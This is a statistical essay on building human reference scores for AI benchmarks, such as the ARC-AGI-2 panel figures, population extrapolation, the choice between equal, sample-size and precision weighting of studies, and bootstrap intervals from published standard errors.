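The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have several human baselines, from 60% to 100%, although the results come from one testing program. Between November 2024 and May 2025, the benchmark's creators invited 407 members of the public to 90-minute sessions in a conference room. They paid each person $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. *ARC-AGI-2* and the press coverage contain at least five figures:

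| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | average score reported at the launch |
| 62% | successful attempts at all the test grids, including puzzles later dropped |
| 66% | successful attempts at test grids after the puzzles were selected |
| 75% | success rate when results are grouped by puzzle |
| 100% | puzzles that at least two people solved |

When the benchmark came out in 2025, eWeek reported the 60% as the score of a "human panel". The official leaderboard has since used the same phrase for the 100%. A reader who sees only the label could easily assume both numbers measure the same thing.

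The 100% comes from how the creators chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. Nobody could have scored 100% on the benchmark in this testing, since the average participant attempted only about 33 of the 1,848 grids.

A panel figure also rises with the number of people on the panel. If each person has a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of the others, the chance that at least two succeed is 36% with two people, 82% with four and 99.8% with ten. These numbers are only illustrative because the real puzzles vary in difficulty, but a group whose members average 60% can produce a panel figure close to 100%.

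AI systems also solve more as a group than individually. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that in a 2020 competition on the original ARC puzzles, the best program solved 20% and all the entries together solved 49%. Comparing a single AI system with a panel of people therefore gives the people an advantage that a panel of AI systems would also have.

The 100% is still useful for showing that ordinary people can solve every puzzle, so an AI system's failures aren't due to impossible puzzles. But it isn't an estimate of how well a person does.

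The averages for individuals also have problems. The creators counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had limited time and earned $5 for each success, so they had a reason to skip hard puzzles quickly, and those skips count as failures. An average person who tried hard at every puzzle might therefore do better than 60%. The 75%, however, may be too high because it seems to include many of the easier puzzles that the creators published for training. For a set that they use to test AI, one estimate from a chart in the paper is about 53%, since roughly nine people tried each puzzle and an average of 4.8 solved it.

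The effect of recruitment is less clear. Performance was not strongly linked to occupation or to experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles, so a different mix of professions in that conference room might have changed the scores little. On the original ARC puzzles, however, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 77% for crowd workers and 98% for science and engineering graduates. It classes the graduates' score as a committee result, so the 21-point gap could come from differences between the two groups, from combining the graduates' answers, or from both.

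Whether AI is above or below the human level now depends on which of these figures is used. In the 2026 ARC Prize results, announced on December 4, the best system scored 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three other teams also passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model and four modest graphics processors. These scores are below the panel's 100% but well above every average for individuals, so AI does better than a typical person on these puzzles.

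Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player must discover. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes testing 458 people and again emphasizes that people can solve 100% of the games. But in the data for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Success ranged from 10 of 10 players on one game to 2 of 14 on another.

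AI systems' scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves they need compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation originally used the second-best human player on each level for this comparison, but switched to the median player because one lucky run could set the standard. This and another change to the formula raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But the switch made it much clearer what the scores measure, because they now compare AI systems with a typical player.

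Test conditions also affect AI scores. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard setup. A human reference can't correct for this difference, so researchers have to decide which setup corresponds to what the human players could do, given that people naturally remember what they were thinking a move ago.

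### Extrapolating to the world's population

One proposed remedy is to keep the existing studies and estimate how a broader population would have done. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use language models to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person from today's world population would answer a question correctly under similar exam conditions.

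They give a language model the question and its answer, a description of the people who took the test, and the percentage who answered correctly. They then describe the target population and ask what percentage of it would answer correctly. The model is supposed to allow for differences in age, schooling, language, health and how much people forget after leaving school. This resembles the poststratification of Study A by education, except that the language model estimates the scores of people nobody tested.

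Romero and colleagues convert each estimated success rate, p, to a difficulty level of −log(p). With logarithms to base 10, a question that 10% of the world's people could answer is at level 1, and one that 1% could answer is at level 2. They aim to create scales on which "human level" means the same thing for every benchmark, including those without human results.

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants or a single country, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone in the study. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren.

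On ICAR, using the subgroup's own success rate without adjustment gave an average error of 6.8 points, so the language models improved the estimates. On TIMSS, the subgroups' own rates had a correlation of about 0.83 with the full results, compared with only about 0.5 to 0.7 for the language models' estimates. The unadjusted TIMSS rates were therefore better for ranking questions by difficulty.

The real task is also harder than the check, in which the subgroup was part of the population whose results the model had to estimate. Most of the world's people are outside the populations in the existing studies, and Romero and colleagues found that errors grow with cultural distance. They also warn that language models have Western and English-speaking biases. These errors could go in the same direction on many questions, in which case averaging over more questions wouldn't remove them.

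Small errors matter most for hard questions. If 2% of people can answer a question and the estimate is 5%, the error is 3 percentage points, but the difficulty level falls from 1.7 to 1.3. These questions are also the most likely to distinguish a strong AI system from people.

The Policy Lab considered using this extrapolation in its own analysis but judged it too fragile for now. The analysis uses ADeLe, the set of scales Romero and colleagues started from, which rates questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as reasoning, attention and subject knowledge. The analysts took 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds and used the international success rates directly. They then imagined a student who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real students got right and fails the rest, as a rough stand-in for someone in the top fifth.

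AI models overtook this imaginary student in 2023 or 2024 on every ability where a comparison was possible. The student is more consistent than any real one, since real students miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right. The reference also covers only one age group. But the claim is easier to defend than one about the whole world, because the success rates behind it come from people who took the test.

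### Testing one representative sample

The other remedy is to test one group of people on every task instead of combining mismatched studies. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the proposal from Google DeepMind, calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. They would do the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. The comparison would show what percentage of the sample an AI system outperforms on each of ten broad abilities.

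If everyone takes every test, the gaps that put average humans above experts disappear. Researchers would also have individual records for everyone.

One objection is that developers would have to pay to repeat this testing with new participants whenever they replaced their tasks with harder ones. The proposal also recommends keeping the tasks private so that AI systems can't learn the answers in advance. Published human results for familiar tests would therefore be of little use.

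Using a single sample also leaves open which people should represent humans. DeepMind's schooling requirement excludes many of the people in Romero and colleagues' target population, and an AI system could rank differently against the two groups. DeepMind includes the requirement because real-world work, it argues, depends on abilities that people usually develop through formal education. That makes sense for a question about work, but not for one about humanity as a whole. The proposal also doesn't specify which country or countries the sample should represent, and that choice would affect the results of any test that depends on language or schooling.

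The sample would include almost no specialists. If one adult in 10,000 were an expert in a certain branch of chemistry, a sample of 1,000 would probably include none, so a researcher who wanted an expert reference would still have to recruit experts separately. The top of the range is also uncertain, because the 99th percentile of 1,000 people depends on about ten of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do. It lists the main sources of uncertainty as the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended ability, and randomness in the AI system's answers, but it leaves out chance variation in who is sampled.

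## Equal weights, sample-size weights and precision weights

Once the four means are comparable, a researcher has to decide how much each study counts. The common rules all have the same form:

human reference = Σwᵢmᵢ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + w₄m₄

Here mᵢ is the mean of study i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the result lies between the lowest and highest means, which are 62 and 81 in the example.

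### What each rule estimates

The equal-study average gives each of k studies a weight of 1/k. The sample-weighted average weights each study by its share of all participants, nᵢ/Σnⱼ. The precision-weighted average weights each study in proportion to one over its squared standard error, so wᵢ = (1/SEᵢ²)/Σ(1/SEⱼ²).

| | Equal-study | Sample-weighted | Precision-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of Study A (mean 62) | 25% | 81% | 71% |
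| Weight of Study B (mean 74) | 25% | 8% | 13% |
| Weight of Study C (mean 81) | 25% | 5% | 11% |
| Weight of Study D (mean 70) | 25% | 6% | 5% |
| Combined mean | 71.75 | 64.4 | 66.1 |

The AI system's score of 76 is above all three combined means, but its lead is about 4 points with the first rule and almost 12 with the second.

The three rules estimate different quantities. The equal-study average is the average result of a study, and the sample-weighted average is the average score of a person in the combined sample of 495. The sample-weighted average requires only each study's mean and number of participants, so it also works for studies that report only summary data.

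If all four studies have the same true mean and differ only by chance, the precision-weighted average estimates that mean, and no other weights give a smaller standard error. If the true means differ, it estimates a mixture of them that is harder to describe. Since SE² = SD²/n in a simple sample, a study's weight is proportional to n/SD², so a study gets more weight if it recruits very similar people. Study C has 25 participants and Study D has 30, but Study C gets more than twice the weight because its participants' scores vary less.

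With percentage scores, precision weighting can also favor studies with means near 0% or 100%. Suppose two studies each test 100 people on one pass-or-fail question, and 50% pass in the first study and 95% in the second. Weighting the studies equally gives an average of 72.5%. Precision weighting gives the second study 84% of the weight and raises the average to 87.8%, only because pass-or-fail results vary less when nearly everyone passes.

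### When the choice of weights matters

If two rules give the studies weights wᵢ and vᵢ, their averages differ by Σ(wᵢ − vᵢ)mᵢ, where mᵢ is the mean of study i. This difference is large only if the rules give different weights to studies with unusual means, as they do for Study A in the example. Without Study A, the three rules give 75.0, 74.6 and 76.0, so almost all of the difference between their original averages comes from how they weight that study.

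When the means being combined are similar, the choice of weights barely changes the result. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models understand social situations in videos, using 1,000 questions on eight abilities, such as recognizing what someone needs or judging when to step in. For a human baseline, five people each answered the same 300 randomly chosen questions. They got 85.27% right when every answer counted equally and 84.82% when each of the eight abilities counted equally.

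The 0.45-point difference doesn't change where any of the 17 AI models ranks relative to people. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 85.68% with abilities weighted equally, which is above both human figures. The next best scored 82.34%, below both. The like-for-like human figure is still 84.82%, because Hu and colleagues also weighted abilities equally when scoring the models. The small human sample is a bigger concern than the choice of weights. Only five people took the test, and a different five could easily move the human score by more than half a point. Reweighting questions or abilities wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

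### The effective number of studies

Weights can be so uneven that a collection of many studies behaves like a much smaller one. A standard measure of this is the effective number, usually credited to the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective number = 1/Σwᵢ²

With four equal weights, the effective number of studies is 1/(4 × 0.25²), or 4. If one study has all the weight, it is 1. The sample-size weights in the example give 1/(0.81² + 0.08² + 0.05² + 0.06²), or 1.5, and the precision weights give 1.9. A reader told that a human reference combines four studies would probably not guess that the effective number is this low.

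The same formula works for people who contribute different amounts of data to one study. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analyzed records of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and rely on hints. They calculated how often each card should have failed if the player knew only the literal meaning of the hints, and subtracted how often the cards actually failed. A positive gap means players failed less often than expected from the literal hints alone.

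In the games that people played with AI partners, 228 participants played 15,472 cards. Two of them played 4,354 and 3,847 cards, together 53% of the total, while the median participant played only two games. The effective number of participants was 6.9 because these two played so much. Their shares of 28% and 25% would keep the effective number below 7.1 even if the other 226 had all played the same number of cards.

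Despite this concentration, the choice of weighting changed the overall result only moderately. The gap was 16.4 percentage points with every card counted equally and 14.6 with every participant counted equally. When Fukushima and colleagues left out the two most active players, the gap was 16.8, so those two had little effect on the average.

A finer comparison between two of the AI partners, Full and Intentional, did depend on the weights. Both chose their hints by considering what the human would do next. The gap was 3.9 points larger with Full than with Intentional when every card counted equally, but 0.3 points smaller when every participant counted equally. Fukushima and colleagues therefore decline to rank the two. A low effective number means that one or two contributors could have changed an average, though it doesn't show that the average is wrong.

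Equal weighting has a drawback here too, because 106 of the 228 participants played a single game, and each of them counts as much as someone who played thousands of cards. The single-game players' individual results are very noisy, which is the main reason for not weighting everything equally.

### How weights affect the standard error

The trade-off between noisy small studies and dominant large ones can be calculated. Suppose that study i's mean is

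mᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average true mean across studies of this kind, uᵢ is the amount by which this study's true mean differs from μ, and eᵢ is the error from testing a limited number of people. The variance of uᵢ is the between-study variance, τ², and the variance of eᵢ is SEᵢ². If these deviations are independent and the weights are fixed in advance, the variance of the weighted average is

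Σwᵢ²(τ² + SEᵢ²) = τ²Σwᵢ² + Σwᵢ²SEᵢ²

The weights are squared because doubling an estimate quadruples its variance. The first term comes from differences between studies and equals τ² divided by the effective number of studies, so it is smallest with equal weights. The second term comes from sampling people and is smallest with precision weights.

In the example, the variance of the equal-study average is τ²/4 + 1.08, where τ is the between-study SD. The variance is 0.67τ² + 0.48 for the sample-weighted average and 0.54τ² + 0.45 for the precision-weighted average. The equal-study average is therefore less variable than the sample-weighted average when τ exceeds about 1.2 points, and less variable than the precision-weighted average when τ exceeds about 1.5 points.

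| Between-study SD | SE with equal weights | SE with sample weights | SE with precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

These thresholds are low. The four means run from 62 to 81, which is unlikely if the true means differ by only a point or so. If the true means did vary that little, equal weighting would raise the standard error only from 0.7 to about 1.0. If they vary by 5 points, precision weighting raises the standard error from 2.7 to 3.7.

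Recruiting more people for Study A wouldn't solve this. Suppose τ is 5 and Study A has so many participants that its sampling error disappears. Its true mean could still differ from the average study's by 5 points or more, and because Study A has 81% of the weight, most of that difference would enter the human reference.

The formula covers only random variation around μ. It assumes that a study's weight is unrelated to its result, so that high and low deviations cancel out on average. If larger studies tend to have lower means, sample weighting and precision weighting both underestimate μ, and their standard errors don't reflect this bias. Study A is larger and has a lower mean, but four studies are too few to tell whether that is part of a pattern or a coincidence.

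### Random-effects weights

A random-effects analysis allows for both kinds of variation by adding τ² to each study's squared standard error before calculating the weights:

wᵢ is proportional to 1/(τ² + SEᵢ²)

If τ is zero, these are the ordinary precision weights. As τ grows, the weights approach equality, because the same large number is added to the square of each SE and the difference between an SE of 0.8 and an SE of 3 matters less.

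| Between-study SD | Weight of Study A | Weight of Study D | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 5% | 66.1 |
| 1 | 54% | 9% | 68.4 |
| 2 | 39% | 14% | 70.3 |
| 5 | 28% | 21% | 71.5 |
| 9.8 | 26% | 24% | 71.7 |

The last row uses the between-study SD (τ) estimated by the DerSimonian–Laird method, which has long been the standard. An estimate from four studies is very rough, but in this example that has little effect on the combined mean, which falls between 71.5 and 71.75 for any τ of 5 points or more.

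Random-effects weights are best in theory if the researcher knows τ and study size is unrelated to the result. In practice, they give nearly the same answer as equal weights whenever studies disagree a lot. Equal weights have the advantage of not requiring an estimate of τ, so they don't change when that estimate is revised.

### The case for equal weights

The main argument for counting studies equally is that a study's size reflects its team's budget and recruitment method. Study A may have 400 participants because its team recruited online, where each extra person costs little. That is no reason to think 81% of adults resemble its participants.

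Weighting by sample size would make sense if the teams had divided a population between them and recruited in proportion to the size of each part. If each study instead covered one region, and the regions contained 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the country's adults, those percentages would be the right weights for the national average, however many people each study tested. They give an average of 70.2. Convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, don't correspond to population shares that could be used as weights.

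*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 843 Americans who said how much they would support affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile away. Support could fall when the housing was closer, and the human figure was the difference between owners and renters in the size of that fall. Cai and colleagues calculated this difference separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents, then gave each group a third of the weight. The survey had deliberately recruited extra Republicans, who made up 43% of the sample, so weighting by number of participants would have given Republicans more influence on the result because of how the sample was recruited.

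Cai and colleagues also planned a check that weighted the parties by their observed shares of the sample. This is a sensible test of whether the equal weights matter, but it doesn't produce a figure for American adults, because the sample includes the extra Republicans. The three shares, 33%, 43% and 24%, have an effective number of 2.9, so no party could dominate the result as Study A does in the four-study example.

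Equal weights also protect against mistakes in published standard errors. Mistaking Study D's SE for an SD would raise its precision weight from 5% to 61% and move the combined mean from 66.1 to 68.4, but the equal-study average would stay at 71.75. That average can be calculated even when a paper reports neither a standard error nor the number of participants, although its uncertainty can't be calculated in that case.

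The argument about convenience samples has a weakness, however, because equal weights aren't based on population shares either. Each person in Study C counts 16 times as much as each person in Study A, and nothing about the adult population justifies that ratio. Equal weighting prevents one large online study from dominating the human reference, but it lets the most common research method dominate instead, and which method is most common is partly an accident. If three of four teams had tested students, students would get 75% of the weight.

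Neither equal weighting nor sample-size weighting can estimate the result for the average adult, which requires known population shares or a representative sample. Equal weighting gives the average result of the available studies and keeps one large study from determining the answer. We think this modest target is more useful than the average for the 495 people who happened to take part.

### Small studies and split studies

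The most obvious objection to equal weighting is that a tiny study counts as much as a large one. Suppose a fifth team tests four people, who score 100, 100, 100 and 80. Their mean is 95, with an SE of 5. The equal-study average jumps from 71.75 to 76.4, which moves the human reference from below the AI system's score of 76 to above it. The sample-weighted average rises only from 64.4 to 64.7, and the precision-weighted average from 66.1 to 66.6.

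Random-effects weights don't help much. With τ kept at 9.8, the tiny study still gets 17% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weights, and the combined mean rises to 75.7. The calculation treats differences between studies as the main source of uncertainty, so another study is valuable even if it is small. That reasoning is correct as long as the small study is as sound as the others, but it is less convincing if small studies are more likely to be pilot tests, or if teams publish a result from four people only when it is striking.

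A poorly run study also gets full weight under equal weighting, although a large one would distort the combined mean even more under precision weighting. Inclusion criteria set before looking at the means protect against poor studies better than either weighting rule. They might require at least 20 participants and a working check for careless answers. A minimum of 20 would exclude the team with four participants and keep all four original studies. This cutoff is arbitrary, so it is worth checking whether 10 or 30 would change the conclusion.

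Equal weighting also depends on what counts as one study. If Study C's team had published its 25 participants as two papers, with 12 people in one and 13 in the other and a mean of 81 in both, the equal-study average would rise to 73.6. If Study A's team had split its 400 participants instead, the average would fall to 69.8. No participant's score changes in either case. Sample-size weights and precision weights avoid this problem because the sample sizes or precisions of the two parts add up to those of the original study. Random-effects weights don't avoid it because they treat each part as a separate study with its own independent deviation from μ.

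The remedy is to divide the weight in stages, as Chidichimo and colleagues do with their "study families". Each family gets an equal share of the weight, which is then split among its results. Two papers from Study C's team would get an eighth of the weight each, and the average would return to 71.75. Someone still has to decide which studies belong to the same family, since two laboratories that used the same software and recruitment website might reasonably count as one family or two.

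### The debate among statisticians

Statisticians who study meta-analysis disagree about these weights, partly because they want to estimate different quantities. Most of their work is about treatment effects, but the same formulas apply to means.

Douglas Bonett (2009), in *Meta-Analytic Interval Estimation for Standardized and Unstandardized Mean Differences*, objected to both standard methods. Ordinary precision weighting assumes that every study has the same true effect, which is rarely believable. A random-effects analysis assumes that the studies are a random sample from a larger population of studies, but researchers usually take the studies they can find. Bonett recommended an unweighted average of the studies at hand, with an interval based on their own standard errors. This method needs neither assumption, but its result describes only those studies. In the example, the average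 would be 71.75 with an SE of 1.0, and it could not be used to predict what a fifth team might find.

Jonathan Shuster (2010) was mainly concerned with bias. *Empirical vs Natural Weighting in Random Effects Meta-Analysis* points out that the usual weights treat study sizes as fixed numbers, even though size varies from study to study. If size and result are related, the weighted average is a biased estimate of the average study's result. Shuster proposed an unweighted average to estimate the result for the average study, and a separate calculation for the average patient. This is the same distinction as the one between 71.75 and 64.4.

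*A Re-evaluation of Fixed Effect(s) Meta-analysis*, by Kenneth Rice, Julian Higgins and Thomas Lumley (2018), gives the best defense of precision weighting. It argues that the precision-weighted average is meaningful even when the true effects differ, because it estimates the average effect in a combined population where each study's population is weighted by how much information the study provides. On this view, precision weighting doesn't require a single true effect, so Bonett's first objection applies to a common interpretation of the method rather than to the method itself.

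We find this mathematically persuasive but less useful for a human reference. If Study A's team had tested 1,600 people instead of 400, with the same mean and SD, the precision-weighted average would fall from 66.1 to 63.3. It would also estimate something different, since Study A would then provide 91% of the information. That can be acceptable for a drug trial, where the question may be whether a treatment works at all, but a figure that people will read as "how well humans do" shouldn't depend on how many people one team tested.

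### An argument from scores on different tasks

AI researchers also average results from several human studies when each study used a different task. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents play the participants in 12 classic experiments on reasoning, economic games and social behavior. It scored each experiment by how well the agents' results supported the same conclusions as the human results. The human samples ranged from tens of people to more than 2,100, but each experiment counted equally in the overall score.

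Liu and colleagues didn't use precision weights because, they write, meta-analysis assumes that studies estimate one shared quantity, whereas a benchmark measures an agent's ability across separate tasks. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on an experiment with 2,100 participants and 0.2 on another with 50. Weighting by participants gives an average of 0.88, which hides the failure on the second experiment. Equal weighting gives 0.55, which is the better summary if both tasks matter equally.

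This argument doesn't apply directly to human means on one task. The four studies in our example all used the same test, so a low weight for Study C wouldn't hide a separate ability. If all four had the same true mean, giving Study A most of the weight would be efficient. If the true means differ, the dominance of one large study is still a concern, but because of the between-study variance and the choice of target, not the importance of separate tasks. Liu and colleagues also describe meta-analysis too narrowly, since random-effects methods don't assume that every study has the same true mean.

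Their second argument is that anyone can increase the number of simulated participants. With precision weights, a developer could run more simulations to shrink the standard error on some tasks, which would change the overall score without making the agents any more like people. This couldn't happen in their own tests, because they set each agent sample to the size of the original human sample. A later paper on the same benchmark, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, acknowledges this and argues only that the number of simulated people shouldn't determine the weights.

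This argument is weaker for human data because real participants are much harder to add. It still applies to a lesser degree, because online participants cost less than laboratory participants and precision weights therefore favor online studies. The argument also supports excluding the AI system's results when calculating the human reference. Testing the system 1,000 times instead of 100 makes its score more precise but should not change the reference.

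The later paper's weighting formula is also useful for human data. In the paper's comparison of effect sizes, each statistical test gets a weight of 1/(K × H × T), where K is the number of studies, H is the number of hypotheses in the study, and T is the number of tests of that hypothesis. For example, if there are 12 studies and one has three hypotheses, each of two tests of the same hypothesis in that study gets 1/72 of the total weight. Dividing the weight in these stages stops a team from gaining influence by splitting its results.

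The two papers also average results within a study differently. The first converted scores to another scale, averaged them there and converted the average back, which gives scores near 0 or 1 extra influence. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.99 combine to 0.91, although their ordinary average is about 0.75. The later paper switched to ordinary averages for this reason. Anyone combining human means should watch for this problem, because a method can look unweighted and still give extreme results more influence.

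Equal weighting across tasks has the same weakness as equal weighting across studies, because the result depends on which ones are in the collection. The benchmark's 12 experiments include four from each of three fields, so weighting experiments equally happens to weight the fields equally too. But the platform accepts contributions from other researchers. If they added only eight economic games, that field's share of the weight would rise from a third to 60%, and an agent's overall score could change even if its behavior stayed the same.

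### Choosing a rule for the example

For the four studies, we would use the equal-study average of 71.75 as the main human reference. No population shares are available, and the study means differ by much more than the 1.2 to 1.5 points above which equal weights give a less variable average. No study is tiny, and no two share participants. The random-effects result is practically the same, at 71.7.

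Other collections of studies need different weights. Precision weights would make better use of the data if four laboratories had followed one protocol, recruited from the same pool and found means within a point or two of each other. If one organization had surveyed four regions in proportion to their populations, sample-size weights would give the average across people in those regions.

It is best to choose the weighting rule before seeing the AI system's score. In the example, the system's lead can be 4, 10 or 12 points depending on the weights, so a developer could easily pick a flattering result without misreporting any numbers. Publishing the other two averages next to the main one, along with each study's weight, lets readers see how much the choice of rule affected the lead.

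## Bootstrap intervals when some studies report only a mean and standard error

We can calculate an interval for the equal-study average of 71.75 by resampling participants in Studies A and B and simulating means for Studies C and D. We have no individual scores to resample for C and D, but their published means and standard errors (SEs) are enough to simulate how much each mean might have varied if the team had tested other people.

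### The procedure

The researcher first scores everyone in Studies A and B by the same rules and gives each person one average score. A computer then follows these steps:

1. Draw 400 participants at random from Study A's records, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculate their mean score.
2. Draw 40 participants from Study B's records in the same way and calculate their mean score.
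3. Draw one number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 81 and an SD of 2, and use it as Study C's mean.
4. Draw one number from a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and an SD of 3, and use it as Study D's mean.
5. Add the four means and divide by four.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are 10,000 averages, and sort them. The 95% interval runs from about the 250th to the 9,750th.

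One pass through steps 1 to 5 is called a replicate. It might produce means of 62.6, 71.9, 82.3 and 68.1, which average 71.2.

Redrawing people from Studies A and B is a participant bootstrap. The numbers for Studies C and D are parametric draws, meaning the researcher assumes a type of distribution and sets its mean and spread from the published figures. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes both as substitutes for sampling the original population thousands of times, which nobody can do. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) similarly uses parametric draws for estimates that are roughly normal, and resampling as an alternative where individual data are available.

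The computer has to draw each study's sample from that study's own participants and keep its original sample size. If it drew the samples for A and B from a combined pool of 440 people, both means would be about 63.1, and the four-study average would be about 69.3. When a person has several scores, drawing that person has to include all of them. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems try to recover a paper's research idea from its bibliography, resamples papers in the same way, taking all the AI-generated hypotheses for each paper drawn.

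The replicates measure the uncertainty in the estimate. They are centered on 71.75, the average of the four observed means, and running more of them wouldn't bring that center closer to the true value. The researcher should therefore report 71.75 as the estimate, with the interval from the replicates.

### Checking the result with a formula

With between-study variance left aside, the earlier variance formula for weighted averages gives the SE of an equal-study average without any simulation:

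SE = √(ΣSEᵢ²)/k = √(0.8² + 1.9² + 2² + 3²)/4 = 1.04

The 95% interval is then 71.75 ± 1.96 × 1.04, or about 69.7 to 73.8. The bootstrap should give nearly the same interval, and if it doesn't, the code probably has a mistake.

Hesterberg gives a small real example of this agreement. A student timed the commercials in 10 half hours each of basic cable television and channels that cost extra. The bootstrap SEs of the two means were 0.42 and 0.62 minutes, so the formula for independent samples gives √(0.42² + 0.62²), or 0.75 minutes, as the SE of their difference. Resampling the two groups separately gave 0.76.

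Study D's squared SE is 9 out of a total of about 17.2, so it accounts for just over half of the variance. Study A accounts for less than 4%. Quadrupling Study D's sample from 30 people to 120 would narrow the interval from about ±2.0 to ±1.6, while quadrupling Study A's from 400 to 1,600 would leave it at about ±2.0.

For an equal-study average of means, the formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful when the final figure is a more complicated function of the data, such as the score in *CogArena*, which uses both the human mean and the human SD. A researcher can recalculate such a score in every bootstrap replicate and take percentiles at the end, although for Studies C and D the computer would then have to draw an SD as well as a mean.

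Precision weights raise the same problem. In each replicate, resampling slightly changes the SEs of Studies A and B, and therefore their weights, but the SEs of Studies C and D stay at their published values unless the bootstrap simulates them too. Equal weights avoid this because they don't depend on the data.

### Mistakes that change the width

Mistakes in the treatment of Studies C and D are easy to miss because they leave the average at 71.75 and change only the interval. The effects on the four-study example are large:

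| Treatment of Studies C and D | SE of the average | 95% interval | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw each mean using its SE (correct) | 1.04 | 69.7 to 73.8 | ±2.0 |
| Hold both means fixed | 0.51 | 70.7 to 72.8 | ±1.0 |
| Draw each mean using the SD instead of the SE | 4.84 | 62.3 to 81.2 | ±9.5 |
| Divide the SE by √n again | 0.54 | 70.7 to 72.8 | ±1.1 |

Holding the means of Studies C and D fixed at 81 and 70 leaves out three quarters of the variance and halves the interval's width. A researcher might do this because a program that resamples participants has nothing to resample in those studies. But it treats the studies with the least available information as the most certain, and it would give an interval of zero width if all four studies had published only summaries.

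Drawing Study C's mean with the SD of 10 instead of the SE simulates a study that tested a single person. The resulting interval is so wide that it includes the AI system's score of 76, which lies above the correct interval.

The opposite mistake is to divide by √n when the published figure is already an SE. This can happen when a program is written for SDs and divides every figure by √n. It can also happen when a researcher simulates 25 participants using the published SE of 2 as their SD and then averages them, which gives a mean with an SE of only 0.4. The interval is then almost as narrow as if Studies C and D had been treated as constants.

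A less obvious programming error is to reset the random number generator before each draw, which gives Studies C and D the same random number. Their means then rise and fall together instead of partly canceling out, so the half-width grows to about 2.6.

The researcher can catch all of these mistakes by checking the simulated means before averaging the studies. The SDs of the 10,000 simulated means for each study should be close to 0.8, 1.9, 2 and 3. An SD of 0, 0.4 or 10 for Study C shows which mistake was made. Reusing random numbers doesn't change these SDs, but it makes the correlation between the means for C and D close to 1 when it should be close to 0.

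This check can't catch an error in the published SE. *On inference in parametric survival data models* (2026) explains that a parametric bootstrap reflects the real variation between samples only if its model is correct, whereas resampling the data works in large samples even if the model is wrong. For Study C, the model is a bell curve with an SE of 2. The bell curve is usually a fair assumption because an average of 25 scores tends to follow one more closely than the scores themselves do.

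The SE is the weaker point. If Study C's team had wrongly treated 1,000 answers as independent and published an SE of 1.2, every draw would use that SE, which is too small, and the four-study interval would shrink to ±1.9. The same caution applies to an SE estimated because the paper didn't report one. For a mean estimated from a median, the larger SE that McGrath and colleagues obtain by simulation is the right one for the draws.

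### How many replicates to run

Two runs of the same program give slightly different intervals because the draws are random. Hesterberg reports that Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 200 replicates, or even 25, were enough to estimate an SE and that 1,000 were enough for an interval. *Reconstruction* cites similar guidance, with about 1,000 as adequate and 2,000 as a common choice for intervals. An interval needs more replicates than an SE because its ends depend on the few most extreme results.

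Hesterberg recommends 10,000 bootstrap replicates for routine use. He argues that the older advice to use fewer dates from a time of slow computers, and that two people who analyze the same data shouldn't reach different conclusions because of random draws. About 15,000 replicates are needed for a 95% chance that the share of results beyond an endpoint, intended to be 2.5%, is between 2.25% and 2.75%.

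In the four-study example, each end of the interval would typically move by about 0.09 points between runs with 1,000 replicates and by about 0.03 with 10,000. Both shifts are small compared with the interval's width of 4 points, but 10,000 replicates take a computer only a moment and make the first decimal place fairly stable.

### Small studies

The normal draws for Studies C and D treat their published SEs as exact, although the teams estimated them from only 25 and 30 people. Papadimitropoulou, Stijnen and colleagues (2019), in *One-stage random effects meta-analysis using linear mixed models*, list this as a weakness of the usual way of combining published results. A simple remedy is to draw from a t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but produces extreme values more often:

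simulated mean = published mean + SE × t

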